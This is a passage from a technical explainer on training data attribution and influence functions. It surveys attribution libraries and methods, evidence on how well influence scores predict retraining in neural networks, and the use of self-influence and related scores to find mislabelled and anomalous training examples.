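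The libraries also implement different methods. Bergson provides MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar and EK-FAC. The original dattri library, from 2024, offers conjugate gradient, the stochastic series, TracIn, relative influence, TRAK and representer points, but handles only smaller models. LogIX stores compressed gradients and needs the whole model to fit on each GPU. dattri-LLM can record gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code, which helps developers who may want to compute attributions later.

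Developers can further reduce the computing resources needed by fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, so only those matrices need gradients. Quirke and colleagues used LoRA to run MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, far beyond what MAGIC could handle with all parameters in the timing test. Bergson also accepts queries about behaviors that have no single correct answer, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. Another model rates a set of generated answers, and the library builds the query gradient from the ratings.

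| Model and purpose | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or very small network | Exact Hessian, or conjugate gradient | Cost rises steeply with the number of parameters |
| Small model, effects averaged over many training runs | Datamodels | Hundreds of training runs or more |
| Classifier with millions of parameters, a few queries | Stochastic series, with a generous number of neighbours if time is short | A new solve for each query; narrowing misses influential examples |
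| Fine-tuned language model of about 100 million parameters, or a larger one with LoRA, where the exact order matters | MAGIC | Needs control of the training run; one sweep per query |
| Fine-tuned model of 1 to 7 billion parameters, dozens of queries | AdamW-influence on selected coordinates | Needs the optimiser's state at each training step |
| Finished model of up to about 14 billion parameters, no checkpoints | EK-FAC, compressed if memory is short | Assumes that training ended near a minimum |
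| Pretraining corpus, thousands of queries | TrackStar | Very large index; can suppress what the queries share |
| Model of 70 billion parameters or more | Gradient cosine or compressed K-FAC on a sample of the data | Examples outside the sample get no score |
| Quick first look at any size | Nearest neighbours in representation space | Ignores labels and measures only similarity |

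## How well the scores predict retraining

Reading a ranked list from the top makes sense only if the examples there matter more to the query than those further down. This can be tested by retraining the model without some of the examples. For regularised logistic regression, the scores predict the results of retraining well. For neural networks, the correlation between the scores and the results ranges from above 0.9 to about zero, depending on the network, the query and the retraining method.

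### Three assumptions that networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop training a network before that, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They then trained it for two more passes over the same data, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 while the loss on another rose by 0.066. Shifts of that size can easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

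Influence functions also assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. In a trained network, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature along its principal directions, are close to zero, and some are negative. Dividing by a curvature near zero inflates a score, and dividing by a negative one reverses its sign. Damping adds a constant to every curvature, but it prevents the reversal only if the constant exceeds the magnitude of the most negative curvature. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a curvature of about −5 in a ResNet whose regularisation was around 0.0001. Conjugate gradient produced scores with no predictive power in their experiments, so they switched to a related solver that doesn't need positive curvature.

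The last assumption is that there is only one solution. A strictly convex loss has a single minimum, so retraining ends there wherever it starts. A network's loss has many minima, and the initial weights and batch order affect which one training finds. Schioppa and colleagues proved that part of the argument holds without convexity. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, a small change in an example's weight moves the trained parameters to a nearby stationary point, and the influence function correctly gives the direction. However, a new training run may not end at that point.

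The starting point for retraining therefore matters. A cold start retrains from the initial weights. A warm start continues from the trained parameters with the example removed, which is closer to what the derivation describes.

### The fragility experiments

Basu and colleagues first tested a network small enough for an exact Hessian, with one hidden layer of five units, trained on the Iris flower measurements. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the top-scoring sixth of the training examples and did a warm-start retraining without each one in turn. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Without weight decay, it was 0.51. In a separate comparison, widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the Hessian was exact, approximation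 error in it can't explain these drops.

They then used larger image classifiers, with two queries for each: the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. All the networks were trained with weight decay. The rank correlations below cover the 40 highest-scoring training examples for each query.

| Network | Handwritten digits, highest-loss query | Handwritten digits, median query | CIFAR-10 photographs, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10 photographs, median query |
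|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Correlations were generally lower for deeper networks, and they depended nearly as much on the query as on the network. Even for a convolutional network with only 2,600 parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Weight decay did not always help: for VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss query was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it. On ImageNet, the correlations for two randomly chosen queries were below 0.15.

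These correlations show that the scores predict the exact order poorly, but the test is severe. Each cell of the table rests on one query and 40 training examples, all from the top of the list, whose true effects may be similar. With a correlation of 0.2 within the top 40, those examples could still matter far more than the rest of the training set. When Basu and colleagues tested examples from around the 30th percentile of the small network's scores, the correlations were much lower than at the top.

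### Different runs, different lists

A score could also fail to match retraining because retraining itself gives inconsistent results. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested this with a small convolutional network that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training examples and 200 queries. They changed one thing at a time (the initial weights, the order of the data or the batch size), trained four models for each comparison, and compared the scores across all six pairs of models. One of their measures is the share of examples that the top tenths of two lists have in common, which would be about 10% for unrelated lists.

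| Method | Rank correlation, new initial weights | Top-tenth overlap, new initial weights | Top-tenth overlap, new data order | Top-tenth overlap, new batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Influence functions, exact inverse Hessian | 0.01 | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| TracIn from checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% | 79% | 75% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% | 84% | 80% |
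| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 82% | 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 71% | 72% |

Leave-one-out retraining is supposed to be the gold standard, but its rankings from two sets of initial weights were almost unrelated, so no estimate computed from one model could have predicted both. The task probably makes the disagreement look worse than usual. The classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate, so removing one example out of 1,000 would change most query losses very little, and the ranking would be largely noise.

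High overlap alone doesn't make a method useful, since ranking examples by length would be perfectly stable. Representer points and the two plain gradient methods were the least sensitive to the training run, but they were also the worst at finding examples that Karthikeyan and Søgaard had poisoned. They propose averaging each example's score over several trained models. The averages were much more stable, and averaged TracIn scores found the poisoned examples best.

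*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) attributes variation in retraining results to differences in initial weights and batch composition. It recommends treating each score as a distribution and checking the variance before trusting the score.

### What the damped estimate approximates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters that result from changing one example's weight while holding the model's predictions on the training set, and the parameters themselves, close to where they were. In the notation used here,

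PBRF(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ now means the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are a minimum. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, as before. The last term penalises movement of the parameters, and λ is the damping constant. Dᵢ penalises changes in the model's output on training example i. If y₀ is the output at θ₀, y the output at θ, and ℓᵢ(y) the loss of output y against the example's label, then

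Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y₀) − ∇ℓᵢ(y₀)ᵀ(y − y₀)

The first term of the PBRF (proximal Bregman response function) is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For half the squared error, it is ½(y − y₀)², where y is the new output and y₀ the old one, so it doesn't depend on the label. The term is therefore smallest when the model repeats its old predictions, right or wrong, whereas ordinary retraining rewards fitting the labels.

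The earlier example of an average shows the difference. The training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the minimum is at θ = 4. Suppose training stopped early, at 5. Retraining to the minimum without the 10 gives 2, a change of −3, but −1 of that would have come from further training even with the 10 included. With λ = 0, the PBRF minimises ½(θ − 5)² − ⅛(θ − 10)², which gives 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence function predicts a change of −1.25, which is smaller by a factor of 4/3 because it ignores the reduction in curvature from removing the 10. If training had finished at 4, the PBRF and retraining would both have given 2.

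Bae and colleagues split the distance between the influence estimate and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, because a cold start may reach a different minimum
- the proximity gap, because damping holds the parameters near θ₀
- the non-convergence gap, because retraining includes the effect of training for longer
- the linearisation error, because the estimate is a first-order approximation
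- the solver error, because methods such as the stochastic series only approximate the inverse Hessian product

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" measured each part of the difference between the influence estimate and the result of retraining by how much it changed the network's outputs, deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. In every neural network tested, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model, the three gaps were larger than the two errors. Only the two errors separate the influence estimate from the PBRF.

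For a simple multilayer network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and the change in test loss was 0.01 with cold-start retraining, 0.35 with warm-start retraining and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. LeNet had the lowest correlation with the PBRF, at 0.52. The retraining correlations are low partly because the deleted examples were chosen at random, and most random examples have little effect to predict. Basu and colleagues had deleted top-scoring examples and got better results for LeNet. They also found in a check that cold and warm starts gave similar correlations, which disagrees with the results above.

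The estimates in this comparison replace the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton version, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. For the usual classification loss, this matrix is the same as the Fisher matrix that K-FAC approximates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same damped matrix. The PBRF has become a common reference for judging estimates. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of retraining to evaluate estimates for groups of examples.

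The PBRF takes less compute than full retraining and makes it possible to tell whether an error comes from a bad solver or a bad assumption. Bae and colleagues argue that it also serves most practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, because these don't depend on the exact effects of retraining. That seems right for a developer who only wants candidates to inspect. But a developer who plans to delete the top 500 examples and train again still needs to know what retraining will do, which a good match to the PBRF doesn't establish.

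### Influence fades as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues give a reason why the predictions fail even when nothing is random. Take two training runs with identical batches, and let one example have slightly more or less weight in one of them. After the first step the parameters differ a little. The gradients then differ too, because the model computes them at different parameters, and this adds to the difference. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, the distance between the two runs is at most

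C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

where A limits how steeply the loss and its gradient can change, and C limits how strongly the reweighting changes the gradient. An influence function assumes that the parameters shift in proportion to ε. Once the exponential term is large, that approximation can break down for any change in weight big enough to matter.

The bound is a worst case, but the measured divergence was also exponential for both BERT and a ResNet. To test how this affected the scores, Schioppa and colleagues took a checkpoint and computed scores for 32 training examples and 16 queries. They then continued training with the weight of each of these examples slightly reduced, one at a time, keeping the batches the same. At each step they correlated the 512 scores with the 512 actual differences in query loss. They repeated the experiment 25 times for BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of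 film reviews, and 9 times for the ResNet.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. This limit applies to both TracIn and Hessian-based scores. On this evidence, a score from the final checkpoint predicts the effect of brief fine-tuning. This agrees with the finding of Bae and colleagues, since the PBRF also keeps the model close to where it started. Schioppa and colleagues successfully used such scores to correct individual errors with brief fine-tuning.

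### Better estimates and steadier targets

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) compared Hessian approximations on a controlled classification task and found that more accurate ones consistently gave better scores. This wasn't obvious in advance, because the assumptions behind influence functions fail anyway. How much a more accurate Hessian helps on a large language model is less certain. Sindlinger and colleagues include a version with no curvature in their comparison, and they give reasons to think it is a better choice than it sounds.

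The rescaled scores of Rubinstein and Hopkins account for the curvature lost when an example is removed. They predict the effect of removals better than ordinary scores on a range of real datasets, and expose some data-poisoning attacks that ordinary scores miss. But rescaling only reduces the linearisation error, which was small compared with the gaps in the networks that Bae and colleagues studied. It can't predict which minimum a new training run will reach.

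Influence scores predict retraining much better when the randomness in training is held constant. *MAGIC* (2025) proposes predicting how a particular model would have changed if it had been trained on different data with the same initial weights and batch order. Its scores are nearly exact for that run. A developer who wants to know about training in general has to repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results.

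*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as one random draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. The change can be a shift in the mean, a change in variance, or a distance between the two distributions. In a small regression problem, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would put the second point too low for a developer who wants to know why a model behaves erratically.

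Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that unrolled differentiation approaches influence functions over a long training run. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, so it justifies using the formula on networks better than the original argument did. But it concerns distributions over runs, so the prediction for any single retrained model may still be poor. *f-INE* (2025) takes a related approach and treats influence as a hypothesis test of whether an example's effect can be distinguished from the ordinary variation between runs.

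Benchmark results look much steadier than the individual lists. *dattri* (2024) reports tests of how well the scores from several attribution methods predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. It repeats the tests with five training seeds, and separately with five draws of subsets. The error bars were small except for methods that barely worked. This is consistent with Karthikeyan and Søgaard's findings, because a method can be equally accurate on average for two seeds while ranking different examples highest. A random subset also leaves out many examples at once, so there is a larger effect to measure. Basu and colleagues had suggested that testing groups of examples would be more reliable for large models.

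### Do different methods agree?

If two methods gave similar rankings, a developer could use the one that needs less compute. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that use four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, producing 35 models, and scored 1,000 random documents for each model.

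The methods' rankings of the full set of documents agreed poorly. Rankings from gradient methods had negligible correlation with those from embedding methods. Even among gradient methods, rankings computed with and without the inverse Hessian had little correlation, although the Hessian version was a fast approximation.

Schoenegger and Roth also ran a less strict test. They drew random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document in each pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when the two methods use the same source of information. Among pairs of methods that use different sources, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. The pattern was similar across models.

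The pairwise results need some care because the test fits a separate predictor for each query, and that predictor can learn that a higher score from one method means a lower rank from the other. A method that exactly reversed the order would therefore count as a perfect match. This could explain why the scores with and without the Hessian predict each other fairly well even though their average rank correlation is close to zero. Ignoring the direction may be harmless if the goal is to find examples that matter either way, but a developer looking for harmful examples needs to distinguish them from helpful ones.

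The study did not compare any of the rankings with retraining, so agreement between them does not show that they are accurate. The study does give a reason to distrust mixed pipelines, and Schoenegger and Roth advise against using one family of methods to pre-filter candidates for another, as FastIF does.

### A check to run before reading the list

None of these results says whether a particular list is any good, because the correlations vary so much with the model and the query. A developer who can afford a dozen or so training runs can find out directly:

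1. Train four models on the same data with different seeds, so that the initial weights and the data order both change. When fine-tuning a pretrained model, vary the data order and any newly added layers.
2. Score the training set for the same query with each model, and take the top k examples from each list. Keep harmful and helpful examples apart.
3. For each of the six pairs of lists, divide the number of shared examples by k. Compare the average with k/n, the overlap expected by chance.
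4. Average each example's scores over the four models and rank the examples again.
5. Remove the top k examples of the averaged list and retrain with the same four seeds.
6. Remove k random examples instead, with the same mix of labels, and retrain with the same four seeds. Repeat with another random draw if possible.
7. Compare the changes in query loss, seed by seed.

With 10,000 training examples and k = 100, two unrelated lists would share one example on average. An overlap of 50 is therefore far above chance, even though half of each list is different. Some papers instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of 100 that share 50 examples have a Jaccard similarity of 50/150, or about 0.33.

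Suppose the query loss with the full training set is 0.92, 1.10, 0.98 and 1.04 for the four seeds. After removal of the 100 most harmful examples, it is 0.70, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.77, a fall of at least 0.18 for every seed. After removal of 100 random examples, it is 0.95, 1.02, 1.06 and 0.97, so the changes go in both directions and none exceeds 0.08. The list of harmful examples therefore includes ones that matter. If the two sets of changes overlapped, the list would hardly be worth reading closely. The comparison with random removal is a more useful guide than the total size of the change, because adding up individual scores introduces its own errors.

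Low overlap between seeds is a warning, but the list may still be useful. Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe a case where two training examples lie close together near the boundary between two classes. Removing either one barely moves the boundary because the other holds it in place, but removing both moves it a long way. If hundreds of examples carry the same artifact, different seeds may rank different ones at the top, so the lists could show the same pattern while sharing few examples. The removal test on the averaged list can still succeed then.

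To test the order of the examples as well as their selection, the developer can remove those ranked from k + 1 to 2k. If the order is informative at that scale, removing them should have a smaller effect than removing the first k. When full retraining is impractical, as it is for most pretraining runs, the developer can instead fine-tune the final checkpoint for a few steps with the top examples given less weight, and compare the result with the same steps when random examples are given less weight. This at least tests the scores over the short range in which they have some chance of being right.

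## Finding mislabelled and anomalous examples

If a spam filter's training set contains a lunch invitation with the label "spam", a reviewer can see that the label is wrong without looking at any other example. The ranking only has to bring such examples near the top, and nobody has to work out what they have in common. The usual score for this job is self-influence, the size of an example's influence on its own loss:

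self-influence(z) = ∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The self-influence of a training example z, divided by the number of training examples n, estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the developer removed z and retrained the model. The developer doesn't need a validation set, because z serves as its own query.

### Why wrong labels score high

Suppose the 10 in the earlier average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a typing error for 1.0. Squaring the four gradients gives self-influences of 9, 4, 1 and 36. The 10 stands out because it is the only value pulling the mean up. Removing it raises its loss from 18 to 32.

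In classification, a wrong label usually conflicts with the labels of similar examples, so any fit to it depends on the model having trained on that example. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), clean examples usually have low self-influence because other data support them.

For logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formula shows how self-influence differs from plain loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label and x is its list of features, then

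self-influence = (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

The first factor, like the loss, measures how badly the model fits the label. The second is large for unusual inputs. For example, an email in ordinary words might have p = 0.2 and a second factor of 5, while an email full of rare words has p = 0.5 and a second factor of 50. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.69, so the ordinary email ranks first by loss. Their self-influences are 3.2 and 12.5, so it ranks second by self-influence.

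The reversal helps if the email with rare words is mislabelled. The model may have reached p = 0.5 only by adjusting to that label, in which case the loss understates how badly the label fits. But a correctly labelled email with rare words gets the same boost, so self-influence can also move good examples up the list.

### Spending an inspection budget

The procedure is short:

1. Train the model and compute the self-influence of every training example.
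2. Sort the examples from highest to lowest.
3. Inspect as many from the top as the reviewers have time for.
4. Correct the wrong labels and leave the other examples alone.
5. Retrain, and evaluate the model on held-out data.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples (5%) are mislabelled and the reviewers can inspect 1,000. If they pick at random, they can expect to find 50 errors. If they use the ranking and it has a precision of 40%, meaning that 40% of the inspected examples are mislabelled, they find 400. Random inspection would have to cover 8,000 examples to find that many.

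| Precision among the 1,000 inspected | Errors found | Errors left | Inspections per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (random order) | 50 | 450 | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 300 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 50% (the maximum, with only 500 errors) | 500 | 0 | 2 |

As reviewers work down the ranked list, they learn what fraction of the flagged examples are errors. They need to compare this precision with the base rate, which they can estimate roughly from a separate random sample of 200 examples that should contain about 10 errors. Once the latest batch from the ranked list has no higher error rate than the random sample, the ranking has stopped helping. Reviewers have to read the flagged examples before deleting any, because even at 40% precision, 600 of the 1,000 are correct, and deleting them all would discard more good data than bad.

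### Does self-influence beat plain loss?

Koh and Liang tested the procedure on 4,147 emails from the company Enron. They flipped the labels of a random 10%, or about 415, and trained a logistic regression on the words of the emails. They then simulated a reviewer who goes through the emails in order and corrects each flipped label. They compared ordering the emails by self-influence, by training loss and at random, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

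For each order, they plotted the share of flipped labels found and the accuracy on 1,035 test emails against the share of the training set the reviewer had inspected. With a random order, the first curve is a straight line on average, since inspecting 20% of the emails finds 20% of the flips. A perfect order would find every flip within the first 10%. Ordering the emails by self-influence found the flips faster than ordering them by training loss or at random.

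The loss did better in a later comparison. Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, trained networks on three time-series datasets with some labels flipped. The table gives the percentage of flipped labels found when 10% of the labels were wrong and the reviewer inspected 10% of the data.

| Dataset | Training loss | Influence functions, best of six orders | Representer points, better of two orders | Random |
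|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomaly detection | 94.1 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Character Trajectories | 87.7 | 81.2 | 38.4 | 8.7 |
| FordB | 70.9 | 45.7 | 9.4 | 11.4 |

Loss did best on all three, even though the influence column shows the best of six orders in each row, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The six orders use helpful and harmful scores, computed over the whole dataset or class by class, so this isn't a direct test of self-influence.

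Influence had a clear lead only where the model had failed to learn the task. When half the labels in the synthetic data were flipped, the model's accuracy was 17%. Inspecting half the data then found 83% of the flipped labels using the best influence ranking, but only 17% when starting with the highest losses. The other 83% were in the half with the lowest losses, so a reviewer who knew to start there would have done as well as one using influence.

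Mercier and colleagues also combined the rankings. On the Character Trajectories dataset, adding influence scores to the loss raised the share of flipped labels found from 87.7% to 89.9%. Deleting the suggested examples without inspection worked no better than keeping the mislabelled data.

The attribution method can matter too. *f-INE* tested ranking by self-influence on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels flipped at random. The ranking worked about equally well with f-INE's own scores and with TracIn's. Influence functions were 3.83% behind on average, and TRAK 13.85%.

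Loss can also help find label errors that occur naturally. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) reports a precision of up to 71.5% on widely used test sets and 97% on a proprietary one. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) applies the loss of fine-tuned language models to realistic errors in text datasets and uses crowd workers to verify real ones. A developer should start with loss because training already computes it. Self-influence is worth the extra computation mainly for small models, where it needs little computation and unusual inputs can distort the fit.

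### Scoring against trusted labels

Loss and self-influence both depend on the model's prediction differing from the wrong label, so they reveal little if the model has learned the error. A developer who has some reliably labelled examples can use those as the query instead. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) calls this "validation influence", as opposed to self-influence. Training on a mislabelled example should raise the loss on the reliable ones, which makes the mislabelled example harmful.

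In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took 5,842 handwritten 4s and 5,949 handwritten 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, so all the errors were in one direction. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the model misclassified. At one threshold, these scores flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images (about 1,070) and only 0.40% of the others (about 42), a precision of roughly 96%. A developer would have to choose the threshold without knowing which labels were wrong.

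The method did much worse on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the images that showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as negative, and computed the Hessian for the network's last layer only. Relabelled images still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones scored high too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. Ten images are too few to rule out chance, since a random ten could easily contain one or two wrong labels.

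Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, developed a method that goes beyond scoring examples one at a time. DUTI, short for Debugging Using Trusted Items, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model agree with a few examples verified by an expert. For classification, it gives each training example a new set of label probabilities δᵢ and minimises

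(1/m) Σ cⱼ L(tⱼ, θ) + (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, δᵢ, θ) + (γ/n) Σ (1 − δᵢ(yᵢ))

where θ always stands for the parameters that result from training on the new labels. The first term is the loss on the m trusted items tⱼ, weighted by the expert's confidence cⱼ. The second keeps the new labels consistent with the model that they produce. The third charges for every bit of probability that moves away from an original label yᵢ.

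DUTI starts with the penalty γ just low enough to allow some change to the labels, then halves it repeatedly until the number of flagged examples exceeds the inspection budget. It ranks examples higher the earlier it flags them, and proposes a label for each. An influence function uses only the first step of this calculation, estimating how the loss on the trusted items would change if one label started to shift while all the others stayed fixed.

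Zhang and colleagues illustrated the difference with 100 points along a sine curve. They turned one peak upside down, which gave 24 points wrong values, and placed three trusted points near one side of it. DUTI flagged points throughout the peak. Influence functions and a nearest-neighbour search flagged only points close to the trusted ones and missed half the errors.

They also ran three tests on more realistic data:

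| Task | Training examples | Trusted items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan decisions | 340 | 40 | 96 |
| Adult income | 1,000 | 40 | 218 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 160 | 133 |

On the loan and income data, DUTI had the best trade-off between precision and the share of errors found. On the digits, influence functions flagged errors nearly as well as DUTI but were worse at proposing the right label. DUTI proposed the right label for more than half of the 133 errors in fewer than 200 attempts.

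The loan and income results depend on how Zhang and colleagues defined an error. They trained a classifier on older loan applicants, or on men in the income data, and treated its predictions as the true labels. They counted any training label that disagreed with a prediction as wrong, so any mistake by the classifier became an "error" for DUTI to find. They used the same classifier to label the trusted items.

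DUTI retrains the model at each step of its search, which restricted the implementation to a few thousand training examples, and it assumes a strongly convex loss. It also flags correct examples when the model contradicts a trusted item for reasons other than bad labels, such as being too simple or having no training data near that item.

### Anomalies

An anomaly is an example whose input looks unlike the rest of the training data, whether or not its label is right. One might expect high self-influence here too, because unusual inputs have a large second factor in the formula for logistic regression. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, tested this for several kinds of anomaly, alongside wrong labels. They compared four ways of turning TracIn scores into one number per training example, using a validation set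 that they assumed to be clean:

| Signal | Value for a training example |
|---|---|
| Self-influence | Its TracIn score on itself |
| Marginal influence | The sum of its scores on all validation examples |
| Average absolute influence | The average size of those scores, ignoring their signs |
| GD-class | The lowest of its total scores on the separate validation classes |

Myrtakis and colleagues trained models from scratch on three tabular datasets and fine-tuned pretrained networks on three image datasets. They corrupted 10% of the training data in the main comparison and between 1% and 30% in a further one, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faults found, and set the cut-off using the known number of corrupted examples, which a developer would have to guess.

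Self-influence was the best of the four signals for finding labels flipped at random across all classes, in both tabular and image data. It did worse when the share of wrong labels was small, and much worse when all the wrong labels came from a single class, especially for models trained from scratch. Marginal influence did worst of the four because positive and negative scores cancel when summed.

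None of the signals reliably found anomalies. In one image test, Myrtakis and colleagues added pictures of clothing to a set of handwritten digits and gave them all the same digit label. The fine-tuned network classified these pictures with 100% accuracy, and no signal separated them from the real digits. This fits the formula, because the clothes resemble one another and share a label, so the network learns them easily, and removing one picture changes little when the others remain. The signals also missed images with altered brightness or added stripes.

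In the tabular datasets, the anomalies were members of a class that the experimenters had made rare. The models learned almost nothing about this class. One of them, FT-Transformer, classified 0%, 0% and 0.5% of the rare examples correctly on the three datasets. Self-influence and average absolute influence still found the rare examples on Epsilon, which has two classes, but on the two datasets with more classes the F1 score was close to zero.

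When Myrtakis and colleagues computed self-influence separately for each pass over the data, the scores from FT-Transformer's first pass identified all the rare examples in one of these datasets (Jannis) and gave an F1 score of about 0.6 in the other (Forest Cover). Adding up the scores over the whole run had hidden these examples. A developer who has early checkpoints could therefore try scoring with those alone, though two datasets are weak evidence. Examples of a rare class may also be good data, and deleting them would make the model's weakness worse.

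### Faults that random flips leave out

The usual test is still to flip labels at random. *Integrated Influence* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) both flip 10% of the labels and rank examples by self-influence. *Integrated Influence* explains that this works because randomly mislabelled examples differ from one another as well as from the clean data, so each one contributes most to its own error.

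Real mistakes are often consistent with one another. If the same typing error occurs three times in the earlier average, the values are 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 and 10, and the mean is 6. Each 10 now has a self-influence of 16, but the correct value 1 has a self-influence of 25 and ranks first.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) includes more realistic label noise. One version gives an image the wrong label that a trained model scores highest. Another uses the labels of a single human annotator, which were wrong for 17.23% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 40.20% in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

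*Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) compared self-influence with loss as ways to find labelling errors that follow a rule. One test labelled every Enron training email containing "http" as "spam", and another did the same for emails containing "deal". A third test used pairs of publication records and changed half of the "match" labels to "no match". Each method was scored by the average share of errors found as inspection proceeds, scaled so that a perfect order scores 1. A random order scores about the share of labels that are wrong.

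| Errors | Expected for a random order | Loss | Self-influence | Complaint-driven influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the matching records | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Emails with "http" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Emails with "deal" | 0.175 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Ranking by self-influence was no better than picking at random for finding the mislabelled "deal" emails, and ranking by loss was far worse. A model that has learned to treat "deal" as a sign of spam fits the mislabelled emails well, so other emails have the highest losses. Self-influence also took two days to compute on the Enron data.

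The complaint-driven method starts from a result the user knows is wrong, such as the number of emails containing "deal" that the model classifies as spam. The query is the gap between that number and the correct one, and the method ranks training examples by their influence on this gap. In these experiments, the user supplied the exact correct number. In a separate test on digits, a rough number also worked as long as it correctly indicated whether the model's number was too high or too low.

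Most of these experiments change only the labels, but real training sets also contain missing values, wrong units and outdated records. Filling a missing value with the column's average moves the example towards the centre of the data, which tends to lower its self-influence. A single weight in pounds among thousands in kilograms may well have high self-influence. But if one clinic records every weight in pounds, the model can learn that clinic's records as easily as the network learned the pictures of clothing. An outdated label was correct when entered, and other records from the same period support it.

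Reading such records one at a time may not help either, because a weight of 150 is plausible in both units. A reviewer would notice the mistake only by comparing many patients from the same clinic.

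## What happens when people read the influential examples

Reading the most influential examples together should help a reviewer find faults like the clinic's weights in pounds, but only if the reviewer works out what the examples have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed that this step is left to the reader, and they ran what seems to be the only experiment that measures how often people succeed at it.

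### Nine students look for inserted words

The experiment used film reviews from the website IMDB and a BERT classifier that labels them positive or negative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered the 5,000 training reviews so that certain words gave away the label. They created three kinds of artifact:

- Adjectives: they inserted one of six neutral adjectives ("regular", "cinematic", "dramatic", "bizarre", "artistic" or "mysterious") before a noun phrase in the positive reviews.
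- First names: they replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common ones, such as "Jacob" or "Emma".
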